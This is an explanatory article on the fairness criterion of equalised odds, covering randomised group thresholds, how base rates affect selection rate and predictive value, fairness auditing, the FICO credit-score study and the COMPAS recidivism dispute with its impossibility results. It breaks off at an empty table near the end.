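# Equalised odds by randomised group thresholds: which fairness criteria it can meet, and whether an audit result survives a change in base rates

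## What a fairness audit measures

A classifier is a rule that sorts people into two classes, such as those who will repay a loan and those who will default. Most classifiers in use today are programs that developers fit to past records, and they often make more mistakes, or different kinds of mistakes, in one part of the population than in another. Equalised odds is a proposed fairness standard that a classifier meets when its error rates are the same in every group. The groups are usually ones that discrimination law protects, such as races or sexes. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed the standard in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, along with a way to meet it. Their method leaves the trained classifier as it is and adjusts its decisions afterwards, using a separate cutoff for each group and sometimes a random choice between two cutoffs.

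An auditor checks such a classifier on a sample of past cases. Among the people it will judge later, the share who would in fact repay or reoffend may have risen in one group and fallen in another. Some fairness measures change whenever that share changes, but the true and false positive rates, which equalised odds requires to be equal across groups, need not.

### One group in one table

Suppose a college is considering using a classifier to decide admission to a demanding course. For one year it admits every applicant, records whom the classifier would have accepted, and sees who passes the final exam. In one group of 100 applicants, 40 pass. The classifier would have accepted 30 of those 40 and 12 of the 60 who fail.

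| | Passes (positive) | Fails (negative) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted (marked positive) | 30 | 12 | 42 |
| Rejected (marked negative) | 10 | 48 | 58 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The four inner cells of this confusion table hold the true positives (30), the false positives (12), the false negatives (10) and the true negatives (48). Each rate used to assess fairness is a share of some set of people, and it matters which set.

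| Rate | Symbol | What it is | Value here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | π | Share of the whole group whose true outcome is positive | 40/100 = 0.40 |
| True positive rate | T | Share marked positive, among people whose true outcome is positive | 30/40 = 0.75 |
| False positive rate | F | Share marked positive, among people whose true outcome is negative | 12/60 = 0.20 |
| Selection rate | | Share of the whole group marked positive | 42/100 = 0.42 |
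| Positive predictive value | PPV | Share whose true outcome is positive, among people marked positive | 30/42 = 0.71 |

Doctors call π prevalence, T sensitivity and 1 − F specificity. Computer scientists often call T recall and PPV precision. The false negative rate is 1 − T, so requiring equal true positive rates is the same as requiring equal false negative rates.

A "positive" outcome can be good or bad. At the college it is good, and a false positive is an undeserved place. In studies of recidivism scores such as *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), the positive outcome is reoffending, so a false positive is a person whom the score labels high-risk but who does not reoffend. The textbook chapter *Classification* notes that this reversal often causes confusion, so it helps to check which outcome is labelled positive in each case.

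The table is also reliable only if the decision does not change the outcome. The same chapter gives the example of a school that predicts which students will drop out and then helps them. If the help works, a correct prediction is recorded as a false positive. The college avoids this problem only because nobody acted on the classifier during the trial year.

### Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

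Many classifiers first give each person a score, which is higher when a positive outcome seems more likely, and then accept everyone whose score is at or above a threshold. Moving the threshold changes the confusion table, so the same scores can produce many different classifiers.

*ROC Graphs* (Fawcett, 2003) gives an example with ten positives and ten negatives, whose scores run from 0.9 down to 0.1. With the threshold above every score, the classifier accepts nobody, so F and T are both 0. At a threshold of 0.9 it accepts one positive, which raises T to 0.1 and leaves F at 0. The next person, at 0.8, is also a positive, and the one after that, at 0.7, is a negative, which raises F to 0.1. At 0.54 the classifier has accepted five positives and one negative, so F = 0.1 and T = 0.5. At 0.1 it accepts everyone, and both rates are 1.

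Each threshold gives a pair (F, T), called the operating point. The ROC curve (short for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from signal detection) joins these points as the threshold falls, with F on the horizontal axis and T on the vertical. A good score's curve climbs steeply towards the top left corner, where F is 0 and T is 1. A rule that ignored the applicants and accepted each with probability 0.3 would accept 30 per cent of both positives and negatives, and all such rules lie on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

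The curve depends only on the order of the scores. If the college doubled every score and the threshold, nothing would change. A threshold of 0.5 has no special status. In Fawcett's example, it classifies 60 per cent of the cases correctly, while a threshold of 0.54 classifies 70 per cent correctly.

When the same program scores two groups, their ROC curves usually differ, and a shared threshold usually puts them at different operating points. The 2016 construction searches for one operating point that every group can reach.

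### Three criteria

Ŷ = 1 means that the classifier marks a person positive, Y = 1 means that the person's true outcome is positive, and A is the person's group. P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the share of group a that the classifier marks positive. Researchers have proposed dozens of fairness criteria, but the cases below mostly involve three.

Demographic parity requires the same selection rate in every group:

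P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b).

It answers the complaint that members of one group get fewer of the places than their numbers would warrant.

Equalised odds requires the same F and the same T in every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and for y = 1.

Equalised odds addresses the complaint that two people who would have turned out the same way face different chances of a positive prediction because they belong to different groups. A weaker version, equal opportunity, keeps only the condition for y = 1, so only T has to match. Chouldechova calls the full criterion error rate balance.

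Predictive parity requires the same PPV in every group:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b).

It addresses the complaint that the same mark means different things for different groups, so that accepted applicants from one group are more likely to fail than those from another.

These measures can give very different results, as a second group of 100 applicants to the college shows. Only 20 of them pass. The classifier would have accepted 15 of the 20 who pass and 16 of the 80 who fail, so T = 0.75 and F = 0.20, exactly as in the first group, and equalised odds holds. Yet the selection rate is 31 per cent against 42 in the first group, and PPV is 15/31, or 48 per cent, against 71. An auditor who reported only the error rates would miss both of these large gaps. Chouldechova proved that predictive parity and equal error rates conflict in this way whenever base rates differ and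 the classifier is imperfect.

Which measure should count is a moral question, and people who know the mathematics well disagree about it. Hardt and colleagues had two objections to demographic parity. It lets a decision maker choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the percentages match. It also rules out a perfect classifier when base rates differ. At the college, a perfect classifier would accept 40 from one group and 20 from the other. Equalised odds allows a perfect classifier, but *Classification* explains that the most accurate classifier will generally have unequal error rates when base rates differ, so equalising them makes the classifier worse for some group than it could have been. The chapter responds that the criterion draws attention to who is harmed by mistakes. Both arguments depend on the recorded outcome being a sound measure of what people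 deserve. If the exam itself is unfair to one group, matching error rates against it achieves little.

### Where the base rate enters

Two identities connect the measures, and both come from counting people. In a group of N people, πN have a positive true outcome, and the classifier accepts a share T of them, which makes πTN people. The other (1 − π)N have a negative outcome, and it accepts a share F of those, which makes (1 − π)FN. Add the two and divide by N:

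selection rate = πT + (1 − π)F.

PPV is the share of the accepted who belong to the πTN:

PPV = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F) = πT / selection rate.

For the first group at the college, this gives 0.40 × 0.75 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.42, and 0.30/0.42 = 0.71, which matches the table.

The first identity can be rearranged as F + π(T − F), so when T and F are fixed, the selection rate is a straight line in the base rate with slope T − F. At the college the slope is 0.55, so a 20-point difference in base rate produces the 11-point difference in selection rate between the two groups. The better the classifier separates positives from negatives, the larger T − F is and the more the selection rate changes with the base rate. If T = F, the classifier is useless and its selection rate doesn't depend on the base rate. PPV varies nonlinearly with the base rate. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*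 (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) bases its account of what happens to fairness after deployment on the formulas for selection rate and PPV.

F and T do not contain π. As Fawcett explains, T uses only the column of positives in the confusion table and F only the column of negatives, whereas the base rate depends on the relative size of the two columns. Any measure that draws on both columns will change with their relative size. If the college had ten times as many negatives, 600 applicants would fail and the classifier would accept 120 of them. T would still be 30/40 and F would still be 120/600, or 0.20, but the selection rate would fall from 42 per cent to 23 per cent, and PPV from 71 per cent to 20 per cent. When Fawcett ran the same exercise with two classifiers, neither ROC curve changed, but the curves based on precision changed drastically.

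This calculation assumes that the new negatives resemble the old ones, which may not be true. If the extra 540 failing applicants were mostly people who just missed a pass, they would tend to have higher scores than the original 60, and F would go up. Medicine has long faced the same question. The primer *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* tells doctors to treat sensitivity and specificity as stable properties of a test, but acknowledges that population and study design can make them vary with prevalence. In a large sample of diagnostic studies, Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that higher prevalence was associated with higher sensitivity and lower specificity, meaning higher T and higher F. The absence of π from the formulas therefore shows that F and T can stay the same when base rates change, but not that they will.

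### Audits and certificates

According to Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, a fairness audit needs a sample of cases that the developers did not use in training, with the classifier's decision and the true outcome for each. The auditor does not have to see inside the model. The auditor estimates a rate in each group, subtracts a target such as the average over everyone, and works out how much of the difference could be due to chance.

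They tried this on COMPAS, a commercial score for predicting reoffending, with records of 6,781 people. They formed 58 subgroups by combining race, gender and age, and flagged those whose false positive rate was more than five percentage points above the overall rate. With so many subgroups some false alarms are inevitable, so they set the procedure to keep the expected share of wrong flags at 10 per cent. Certifying that a group is treated acceptably is a separate task, for which they require the stated bounds to hold for all the groups at once. They set this stricter standard because they consider a false certificate more harmful than a false flag.

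*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) sets a lower standard. The auditor tests the hypothesis that every gap is exactly zero and issues a certificate if the test fails to reject it. The fewer people the auditor examines, the easier the certificate is to obtain, because a small sample seldom provides enough evidence to reject the hypothesis. The college has 40 passing applicants in one group and 20 in the other. If the underlying true positive rates were 0.75 and 0.60, an ordinary test at the 5 per cent level would miss that gap roughly four times in five, and the college would get its certificate each time.

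A certificate for a deployed classifier raises a problem beyond sample size, because it is a claim about future decisions. It states that the classifier meets a named criterion, within some tolerance and at some level of confidence, for some population. Tang and colleagues assume that the sample comes from a single fixed population, so their guarantee covers that population. Cherian and Candès start from the same assumption but extend their method to certain specified shifts. Next year's applicants are a different population, so applying an audit result to them requires an argument that the relevant rates will hold. For demographic parity and predictive parity, that argument has to cover the base rates as well as F and T.

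Hardt and colleagues point out that all three criteria depend only on decision, outcome and group, so either task needs just eight counts for two groups, or two tables like the college's. The auditor needs group labels for all three criteria, and outcomes for all but demographic parity. Asiaee and Aryan observe that after deployment, outcomes tend to arrive late or be expensive to collect. Some never arrive. Once the college starts acting on its classifier, for example, the applicants it rejects do not sit the exam, which leaves the bottom row of the table empty. The auditor can still compute PPV, which uses only the top row. T and F each need a full column, so the college can no longer check equalised odds from its own records unless it continues to admit some of the applicants its classifier would reject.

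## Credit scores: how the method works

Hardt and colleagues tested their method, which adjusts a trained model's decisions, on American credit scores. In lending, a positive outcome means that the borrower repays, so a false positive is a loan to someone who defaults, and a false negative is a refusal to someone who would have repaid.

The adjusted rule may use only the model's output, the applicant's group and chance, not the income, payment history or other data that went into the model. Hardt and colleagues call such a rule a derived predictor. To design it, the lender needs only past totals showing how often each combination of output, group and outcome occurred, so an outsider could do the work without seeing the model or any customer's file. To apply it, the lender needs only each applicant's output and group. The rule has to treat people differently according to their group, a practice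 that US employment law restricts.

### Adjusting a yes/no classifier

The simplest case is a model that only accepts or rejects. For each group the lender can then choose two numbers: p, the chance of accepting a person whom the model accepts, and q, the chance of accepting a person whom the model rejects. Among people who would repay, the model accepts a share T and rejects 1 − T, so the new true positive rate is

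T′ = pT + q(1 − T).

The same count among people who would default gives

F′ = pF + q(1 − F).

In this example, the model operates at (F, T) = (0.10, 0.60) for group A. Setting each of p and q to 0 or 1 gives four rules.

| p | q | What the lender does | Operating point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Rejects everyone | (0, 0) |
| 1 | 0 | Follows the model | (0.10, 0.60) |
| 0 | 1 | Reverses the model | (0.90, 0.40) |
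| 1 | 1 | Accepts everyone | (1, 1) |

Values between 0 and 1 fill in the four-sided region with these four points as its corners, and every derived predictor lies within it. Each group has its own region, and equalised odds requires a single point that lies in all of them. Such a point always exists, because the lender can ignore the model and accept everyone with the same probability. That would be useless, so the task is to find the point in the overlap with the lowest expected loss.

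Hardt and colleagues showed that this is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly. With two groups it has four unknowns, a p and a q for each group, all between 0 and 1. Two equations require F′ and T′ to match. If a wrongful refusal costs c₁, a bad loan costs c₂, and π is the base rate among all applicants, the quantity to minimise is

π(1 − T′)c₁ + (1 − π)F′c₂.

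The base rate affects which point costs the lender least, but it does not appear in the two equations that make the groups match. A lender who used an outdated base rate might therefore choose a point that costs more than necessary, but the groups' error rates would still be equal as long as the model's F and T had not changed.

The model predicts less well for a second group, B, with a false positive rate of 0.28 and a true positive rate of 0.68. If half of all applicants would repay and the two kinds of mistake cost the same, the lowest-cost point that both groups can reach is B's own. The lender therefore follows the model for B. For A, it sets p = 1 and q = 0.2, accepting everyone the model accepts and a random fifth of those it rejects. This raises A's false positive rate to 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.28 and its true positive rate to 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.68, matching B's rates and so satisfying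 equalised odds.

### Adjusting a score

A score gives the lender more options, because it can choose from a whole ROC curve for each group. Suppose the model's verdicts for A came from a strict threshold on a score, and a laxer threshold would put A at (0.28, 0.84). B's best usable point on its own curve is still (0.28, 0.68).

Equalised odds requires both groups to have the same true and false positive rates, so giving each group its own threshold is enough only if their ROC curves meet. Apart from their shared ends at (0, 0) and (1, 1), the curves may not meet, or they may cross at a point that suits the lender badly.

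A lender can reach points off the curve by choosing at random between two thresholds. If it uses a strict threshold with probability 1 − q and a lax one with probability q, both error rates are weighted averages of the rates at the two thresholds, so the resulting point lies on the straight line between the two points on the curve. The points a lender can reach this way make up the convex hull of the curve, the shape a rubber band would enclose if stretched around it.

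Two thresholds are always enough to reach the target point. A line from (1, 1) through the target meets the curve at some strict threshold, so the target lies between that threshold and "accept everyone". Choosing between the two at random, with suitable probabilities, achieves the target rates. If the curve has a dent, the hull spans it with a straight line, and mixing thresholds from either side of the dent reaches the points between the curve and that line.

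In practice the lender uses two cutoffs. It accepts everyone above the upper one and rejects everyone below the lower one. People in between would pass the lax threshold and fail the strict one, so it accepts them with probability q.

To satisfy equalised odds, the lender needs a point where all the groups' hulls overlap. If the ROC curves are concave, the upper edge of this overlap is the lowest of the groups' curves at each false positive rate, so the group that the score predicts worst sets the limit for everyone. A group whose curve passes through the chosen point needs only a single threshold, but any group whose curve runs above the point needs randomised thresholds.

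In the example, group A needs randomisation to match group B's true and false positive rates. The lender applies A's strict threshold with probability 0.8 and accepts everyone with probability 0.2. Other mixtures would give the same two rates and so satisfy equalised odds equally well. For example, the lender could choose a cutoff even more lenient than A's lax threshold and reject at least a fifth of the people above it at random. Nobody in A would then be sure of a loan, whereas the highest scorers are sure of one under the first scheme.

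Equal opportunity needs no randomisation if the scores vary smoothly. Only the true positive rate, T, has to match, so the groups' points must be at the same height on the graph but can have different false positive rates. Each group's curve climbs from 0 to 1 and passes through every height, so a single threshold per group can reach any value of T. The point on the curve also has the lowest false positive rate the group can achieve at that height, so the lender has no reason to move off the curve. At T = 0.68, for instance, A's false positive rate would be 0.16 or lower (assuming its curve has no dents), while B's would stay at 0.28. The lender can find the best common height with a simple search that repeatedly discards part of the range, because the cost has only one minimum. A yes/no model offers only one useful point per group, so even equal opportunity generally requires randomisation.

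### How good is the result?

Hardt and colleagues proved that correcting a score after training need not do worse than training a fair model from the start, if the original score is ideal. An ideal score, called the Bayes optimal regressor, gives each person's true probability of a positive outcome, given their group and everything else in their file. The best equalised-odds rule derived from this score and the group is at least as good as any equalised-odds classifier that uses the whole file.

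The proof starts with any classifier that reads the whole file and builds a new rule from it. For each applicant, the new rule randomly draws the file of someone from the same group with the same ideal score, and applies the classifier to that file instead. This swap leaves the error rates and the expected cost unchanged, because the ideal score already contains all the file's information about the outcome. The new rule is a derived predictor, since it depends only on score, group and chance.

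Real scores are not ideal, but a second theorem limits the extra loss this causes. Let d be the largest difference, across all groups, outcomes and thresholds, between the share of people above the threshold under the real score and the share above it under the ideal one. If no mistake carries a loss greater than 1, the best rule derived from the real score has an expected loss per person at most 2√2 × d higher than that of the best possible equalised-odds rule. With d = 0.01, the excess is at most 0.028. With d = 0.10, it could be as much as 0.28, nearly equal to the entire expected loss of 0.30 in the A and B example when each mistake carries a loss of 1.

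The guarantee is therefore useful only when the score is already close to ideal, and a lender can't check this directly because nobody observes the ideal score. Both theorems also assume that the lender knows the exact joint distribution of scores, groups and outcomes, but in practice it has only a sample. Other methods may do better when the score is poor, and comparisons on census data have tested this. Hardt and colleagues add that even a nearly optimal rule may perform badly if the data don't allow good predictions.

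Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, extended the theory to partial fairness, where a decision maker narrows a gap without closing it. They considered every possible decision rule and a wide class of fairness measures, and found that the best trade-offs always use group-specific thresholds on the probability of success, without randomisation. For some measures, the best rule includes an upper threshold, so it prefers people who are less likely to succeed. Their measures compare only one average per group, such as T, so the result does not cover equalised odds, which compares two rates at once and generally needs randomisation to match the second.

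### The credit score study

Hardt and colleagues took their data from the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), which covered a sample of 301,536 TransUnion TransRisk scores from 2003. They treated these as FICO scores, the proprietary ratings that many US lenders use. The scores run from 300 to 850. The researchers divided people into four groups: Asian, black, Hispanic and white. A person counted as a defaulter if they fell at least 90 days behind on at least one account during the following 18 to 24 months.

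For each group, the data gave the share of people below each score and the share of people at each score who did not default. Combining the two gives the number of repayers and defaulters above any cutoff, which is enough to draw each group's ROC curve without individual records.

To calculate profit, Hardt and colleagues needed to know how much a default costs compared with a missed customer. Lenders commonly used a score of 620 as the cutoff for prime-rate loans, and that score corresponded to a non-default rate of 82 per cent. Hardt and colleagues treated this as the break-even point. If the gains from 82 good borrowers just cover the losses from 18 bad ones, a bad loan costs 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as a good loan earns. They then found the most profitable cutoffs under five policies.

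| Policy | How it sets cutoffs | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | For each group, the score at which 82% do not default | 100% |
| Single threshold | One score for everyone, at which 82% overall do not default | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | One cutoff per group, with equal T | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | Two cutoffs and a coin, with equal F and T | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | One cutoff per group, with equal selection rates | 69.8% |

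The single threshold ignores race and cost the lender almost no profit. But among people who would not have defaulted, black people were much less likely to qualify under it than white or Asian people. Demographic parity reversed this disadvantage and cost the lender 30 per cent of its profit, while equal opportunity cost 7 per cent.

Equalised odds cost the lender almost three times as much as equal opportunity, because the score was more accurate for some groups than for others. It was most accurate for white people, who made up about three-quarters of the records with both a score and an outcome. Equal opportunity lets the lender use that extra accuracy to turn away a larger share of white defaulters. Equalised odds prevents this by requiring that defaulters in every group be equally likely to get a loan, so the lender has to classify everyone as poorly as the group that is hardest to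 classify. The lender also lends more cautiously than under equal opportunity, so people who would repay are slightly less likely to get a loan in every group.

The ranking of the policies is more informative than the exact percentages, which depend on the assumed cost ratio and an unusually broad definition of default. Hardt and colleagues estimate that a person with an 18 per cent chance of defaulting on any account has only about a 2 per cent chance of defaulting on a particular new loan. They chose the broad definition partly because it shows the difference between equalised odds and equal opportunity more clearly. They calculated the cutoffs and the profits from the same figures, so the study doesn't test whether the error rates would have matched for later borrowers.

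### Levelling down

The coin can hurt applicants as well as reduce the lender's profit. With its own lax threshold, group A would have a false positive rate of 0.28 and a true positive rate of 0.84. With the coin, its false positive rate is still 0.28, but its true positive rate is 0.68. The lender therefore approves the same share of A's applicants who would default, while the approval rate for those who would repay falls by 16 percentage points. B's qualified applicants gain nothing, since B's true positive rate is 0.68 either way.

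Of 1,000 people in A who would repay, the strict threshold accepts 600 and the lax one accepts 840. Under the coin, only 48 of the extra 240 get a loan, and another 32 loans go to people who score below the lax threshold. So 680 people get loans instead of 840, and some of the 680 have lower scores than people the lender refused.

Philosophers call this levelling down, which means making people equal by making the better-off worse off without benefiting anyone else. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that standard fairness methods do it routinely. They imagine a program that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among black patients than among white ones. Its developers can lower the threshold for flagging black patients, which catches more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. At some point they judge further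 false alarms unacceptable, though a gap remains. They can still close it by flagging fewer white patients, but then more cancers go undetected and no black patient is better off.

Their explanation is that most fairness criteria limit the gap in rates between groups without setting the rates themselves. Developers then choose the most accurate model among those with a small gap. Changing the decisions the model is least sure about loses the least accuracy, and both groups have some of these. Closing the gap by raising the worse-off group's rate and lowering the better-off group's therefore loses less accuracy than raising the worse-off group's rate alone.

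Mittelstadt and colleagues ran sample code from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, to see whether this happens in ordinary use. In both, the gap narrowed partly because the better-off group's rate fell. Neither run used randomised thresholds, so the results are evidence about fairness methods in general, and the researchers acknowledge that the results do not show whether the losses were avoidable. They also criticise the usual practice of reporting only the gap between groups, which hides who has lost. An auditor can show who has lost by reporting F and T separately for each group, before and after the adjustment.

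There is also some evidence from a deployed system. Meta changed how it delivers ads to comply with a legal settlement that set targets for differences between groups. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the change reduced the measured differences but made the ads more expensive to run, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities, which nothing in the settlement prevented.

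Hardt and colleagues answer that equalised odds gives a company a reason to improve its predictions for small groups. A company that only maximises profit otherwise has little reason to do so, because mistakes about a few people cost it little. Under equalised odds, poor predictions for a small group limit what the company can do with every group, so the cost no longer shrinks with the group's size. They add that only the company can improve the predictions. If better data moved B's point up to (0.28, 0.84), the lender could give A its lax threshold, and both groups would have a true positive rate of 0.84.

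This is a reasonable argument for imposing the requirement on a lender that has been neglecting its data, but a weaker defence of the randomisation itself. Hardt and colleagues recommend their adjustment only when better features and more data are no longer an option, and a lender in that situation can do little in response to the incentive. Some of the burden also falls on A's qualified applicants rather than the lender. The argument fits equal opportunity better, because the groups that the score predicts badly get more lenient treatment and the lender pays for the extra defaults. Hardt and colleagues offer no evidence that any company has improved its model in response to either requirement.

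Under equal opportunity, the lender could also keep A at T = 0.84 and lower B's cutoff until B reached 0.84 too, accepting more defaulters from B. Equalised odds rules this out because B's curve doesn't pass through A's point. Unless the score improves, the lender can meet equalised odds only by moving A away from that point.

Mittelstadt and colleagues would replace equality with minimum rates, such as a true positive rate of at least 0.68 in every group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) proposes a compromise that keeps equality as the goal but doesn't let any group's outcomes fall below a baseline set for that group. With a minimum of 0.68, the lender could leave A's rate at 0.84 and B's at 0.68. An auditor testing for equalised odds would fail that lender and pass the one that flips a coin, even though the coin flips help nobody in B. Someone who thinks equality matters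 in itself may accept that verdict, but anyone else would need a further reason, such as the lender's incentive to improve.

### What the statistics cannot reveal

Hardt and colleagues call criteria such as equalised odds oblivious because they don't depend on what the features mean or how the outcomes came about. To show how much such criteria leave out, they constructed two hypothetical scenarios with identical statistics but very different causes.

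Both worlds have two groups of equal size. About 88 per cent of the first group repay their loans, and about 12 per cent of the second.

In the first scenario, the lender knows each applicant's record of financial activity, which reflects whether they will repay. In both groups, the record averages +1 for repayers and −1 for defaulters, with a normal distribution around each average. The lender also knows a trait that reveals the applicant's group, such as the language they speak at home. The trait has no effect on repayment, but it improves the predictions because the groups repay at such different rates. The most accurate score adds 1 to the record for members of the first group and subtracts 1 for members of the second, which looks like profiling.

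In the second world, the lender knows each applicant's wealth. Wealth alone determines the chance of repaying, and the first group is richer. The most accurate score is wealth itself, which does not use group membership.

Hardt and colleagues chose the numbers so that the joint distribution of group, outcome and most accurate score is the same in both scenarios. With a cutoff of 0 for everyone, the operating point is (0.50, 0.98) for the first group and (0.02, 0.50) for the second, so the score fails equalised odds badly. In both scenarios, the lender can fix this by raising the first group's cutoff to +1 and lowering the second's to −1, which puts both groups at (0.16, 0.84). The lender doesn't need to randomise, because the two groups have the same ROC curve and differ only in which threshold gives each point.

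In the first world, the remedy removes the bonus and penalty for group membership, so the lender judges people on their own records. In the second, it requires members of the richer group to show more wealth than members of the poorer group to get the same loan. Some people would defend that as affirmative action, and others would call it discrimination. An audit of error rates can't help resolve this dispute, because it gives the same results in both worlds. Access to the features wouldn't settle it either. Even if an auditor found that wealth equals the sum of the record and the group marker, that would be consistent with either causal account.

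Hardt and colleagues therefore warn that passing their test does not conclusively prove fairness, nor does failing it prove unfairness. They intended the test to find and measure possible problems for people who know the field to investigate. A later paper, *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, argues that no criterion based only on such statistics can settle questions of fairness, and uses explicit causal models instead.

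The two worlds also behave differently when the base rate changes. Suppose the second group's repayment rate rises from 12 to 50 per cent and the lender keeps its adjusted cutoffs. In the first world, the records of repayers and of defaulters look the same as before, so the group stays at (0.16, 0.84) and equalised odds still holds. In the second world, the rate rises because the group has become wealthier. If its new wealth distribution is midway between the two groups' old ones, half of its members repay, and the cutoff of −1 now puts the group at (0.50, 0.98). The first group is still at (0.16, 0.84), so the error rates no longer match. An audit before the change would have given identical results in both worlds.

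## Recidivism scores: which criteria can hold together

As the college example showed, two groups with equal error rates can still have very different selection rates and PPVs. The public argument over COMPAS, a commercial score for predicting reoffending, centred on the conflict between error rates and PPV. For COMPAS, a positive outcome is a new arrest and a positive mark is a high-risk label.

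### The COMPAS dispute

Broward County in Florida used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In 2016 ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* matched the scores of everyone assessed there in 2013 and 2014 to later criminal records. It counted scores of 5 and above, on a scale of 1 to 10, as high risk, and counted a person as reoffending if the police arrested them for a new crime within two years. Its published counts give the following rates.

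| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (π) | 51% | 39% |
| Selection rate (labelled high-risk) | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate (F) | 45% | 23% |
| True positive rate (T) | 72% | 52% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica complained about the error rates. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk label. Among people who did reoffend, 48 per cent of white defendants had a low-risk label, compared with 28 per cent of black defendants.

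Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that the score satisfied predictive parity. As the last row shows, the label was right about equally often for both groups, and the four-point difference is just within what chance could produce in samples of this size. Both sides reported correct numbers but used different criteria.

Chouldechova found that the gap in error rates remained at a stricter cutoff of 7, which some critics preferred. Adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge reduced the gap but did not eliminate it. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for black defendants before the adjustment and 1.7 times as high after it.

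The dataset has known faults. ProPublica matched people by name and date of birth, and in a random sample of 400 cases it found the wrong records attached to 3.75 per cent. ProPublica also said, in its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, that analyses which ignored time included only people with two years of data. But *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a larger error in the two-year dataset, which included too many reoffenders because ProPublica had not applied the same cutoff date to them as to everyone else. Correcting this lowers the overall base rate from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent.

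The mistake barely affects F and T, but it inflates PPV. If F and T stayed the same, the correction would lower the overall PPV from 61 to about 52 per cent. The correction therefore affects ProPublica's complaint less than it affects the exact PPVs.

Correcting the dates cannot fix the outcome measure, because the data record arrests rather than offences. Chouldechova notes that US police cleared only 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes in 2015, so many people recorded as non-reoffenders may have reoffended without being caught. If the police catch offenders in one group more often than in the other, every rate in the table could be misleading.

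### Two impossibility results

Chouldechova showed that the two sides could not both have been satisfied. Among people labelled high-risk, the ratio of false positives to true positives is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Counting people gives the same ratio as (1 − π)F/(πT). Setting the two equal and solving for F gives

F = π/(1 − π) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × T.

If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates π, they cannot have both the same false positive rate F and the same true positive rate T, except in the extreme cases covered below. With a PPV of 59 per cent in both groups, F would have to be 0.73 times T for black defendants and 0.45 times T for white defendants. Lowering the black false positive rate to the white level without changing that PPV would mean missing about 70 per cent of black reoffenders.

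She describes three options: letting F, T or PPV differ between groups. She suggests that letting PPV differ may be best in at least some cases, and that separate cutoffs for each group can achieve this. Her reason is that error rates translate directly into punishment. Based on the published figures, if a high-risk label added a year to a sentence, black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about two and a half months more, on average, than white defendants who would not have.

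Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that estimate a probability. They considered three conditions. The first, calibration within groups, requires every score to match the share of people with that score in each group who have a positive outcome, so 30 per cent of those who score 0.3 must have one. The other two extend equal error rates to scores by requiring that people with positive outcomes have the same average score in both groups, and that those with negative outcomes do too.

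The proof is short. Let y be the average score of positives and x the average score of negatives. Under calibration, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

π = πy + (1 − π)x, which rearranges to π(1 − y) = (1 − π)x.

If x and y are the same in both groups but the base rates differ, this equation has to hold for two different values of π. That is possible only if x = 0 and y = 1, which means the score predicts perfectly. The result covers any way of producing the scores, including random assignment and human judgement. Kleinberg and colleagues did not recommend any one condition over the others.

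### What each pair of criteria requires

The same counting shows which of the three criteria for yes/no decisions can hold together. We assume that two groups, a and b, have different base rates, both strictly between 0 and 1. The decision rule may be randomised, in which case F is the probability that it accepts a negative, T is the probability that it accepts a positive, and the formulas for selection rate and PPV still hold on average.

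Under equalised odds, both groups have the same F and T, and each group's selection rate is F + π(T − F). Subtracting one from the other gives

selection gap = (π_a − π_b)(T − F).

Demographic parity requires this gap to be zero. Since the base rates differ, T must equal F, which makes the rule no better than chance.

Predictive parity is slightly easier to combine with equalised odds. The ratio of good to bad acceptances is πT/((1 − π)F). If F and T are both above zero, this ratio is higher in the group with the higher base rate, and so is PPV. The only useful exception is F = 0, where every acceptance is correct and PPV is 100 per cent in both groups. (The other exception, T = 0, is a rule that accepts only people who will fail.)

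A rule with F = 0 may reject many people who would have succeeded, but it can accept only people who are certain to be positives. A yes/no model that makes false positives and also rejects some negatives cannot identify such people, because any mixture of its verdicts that accepts anyone will accept some negatives. COMPAS scores are also far from certain. ProPublica estimated that even in the highest category, scores 8 to 10, only 61 per cent of men and 48 per cent of women reoffended within two years.

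Demographic parity and predictive parity can hold together in a useful classifier, but if base rates differ, the classifier must separate qualified from unqualified people less well in the group with the higher base rate. If both groups have selection rate s and the same PPV, correct acceptances make up s × PPV of each group, and mistaken acceptances make up s(1 − PPV). Dividing the first by the base rate π gives the true positive rate, T = s × PPV/π, and dividing the second by 1 − π gives the false positive rate, F = s(1 − PPV)/(1 − π). The group with the higher base rate must therefore have a lower T, and also a higher F unless PPV is 100 per cent.

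| Criteria required together | What follows when base rates differ |
|---|---|
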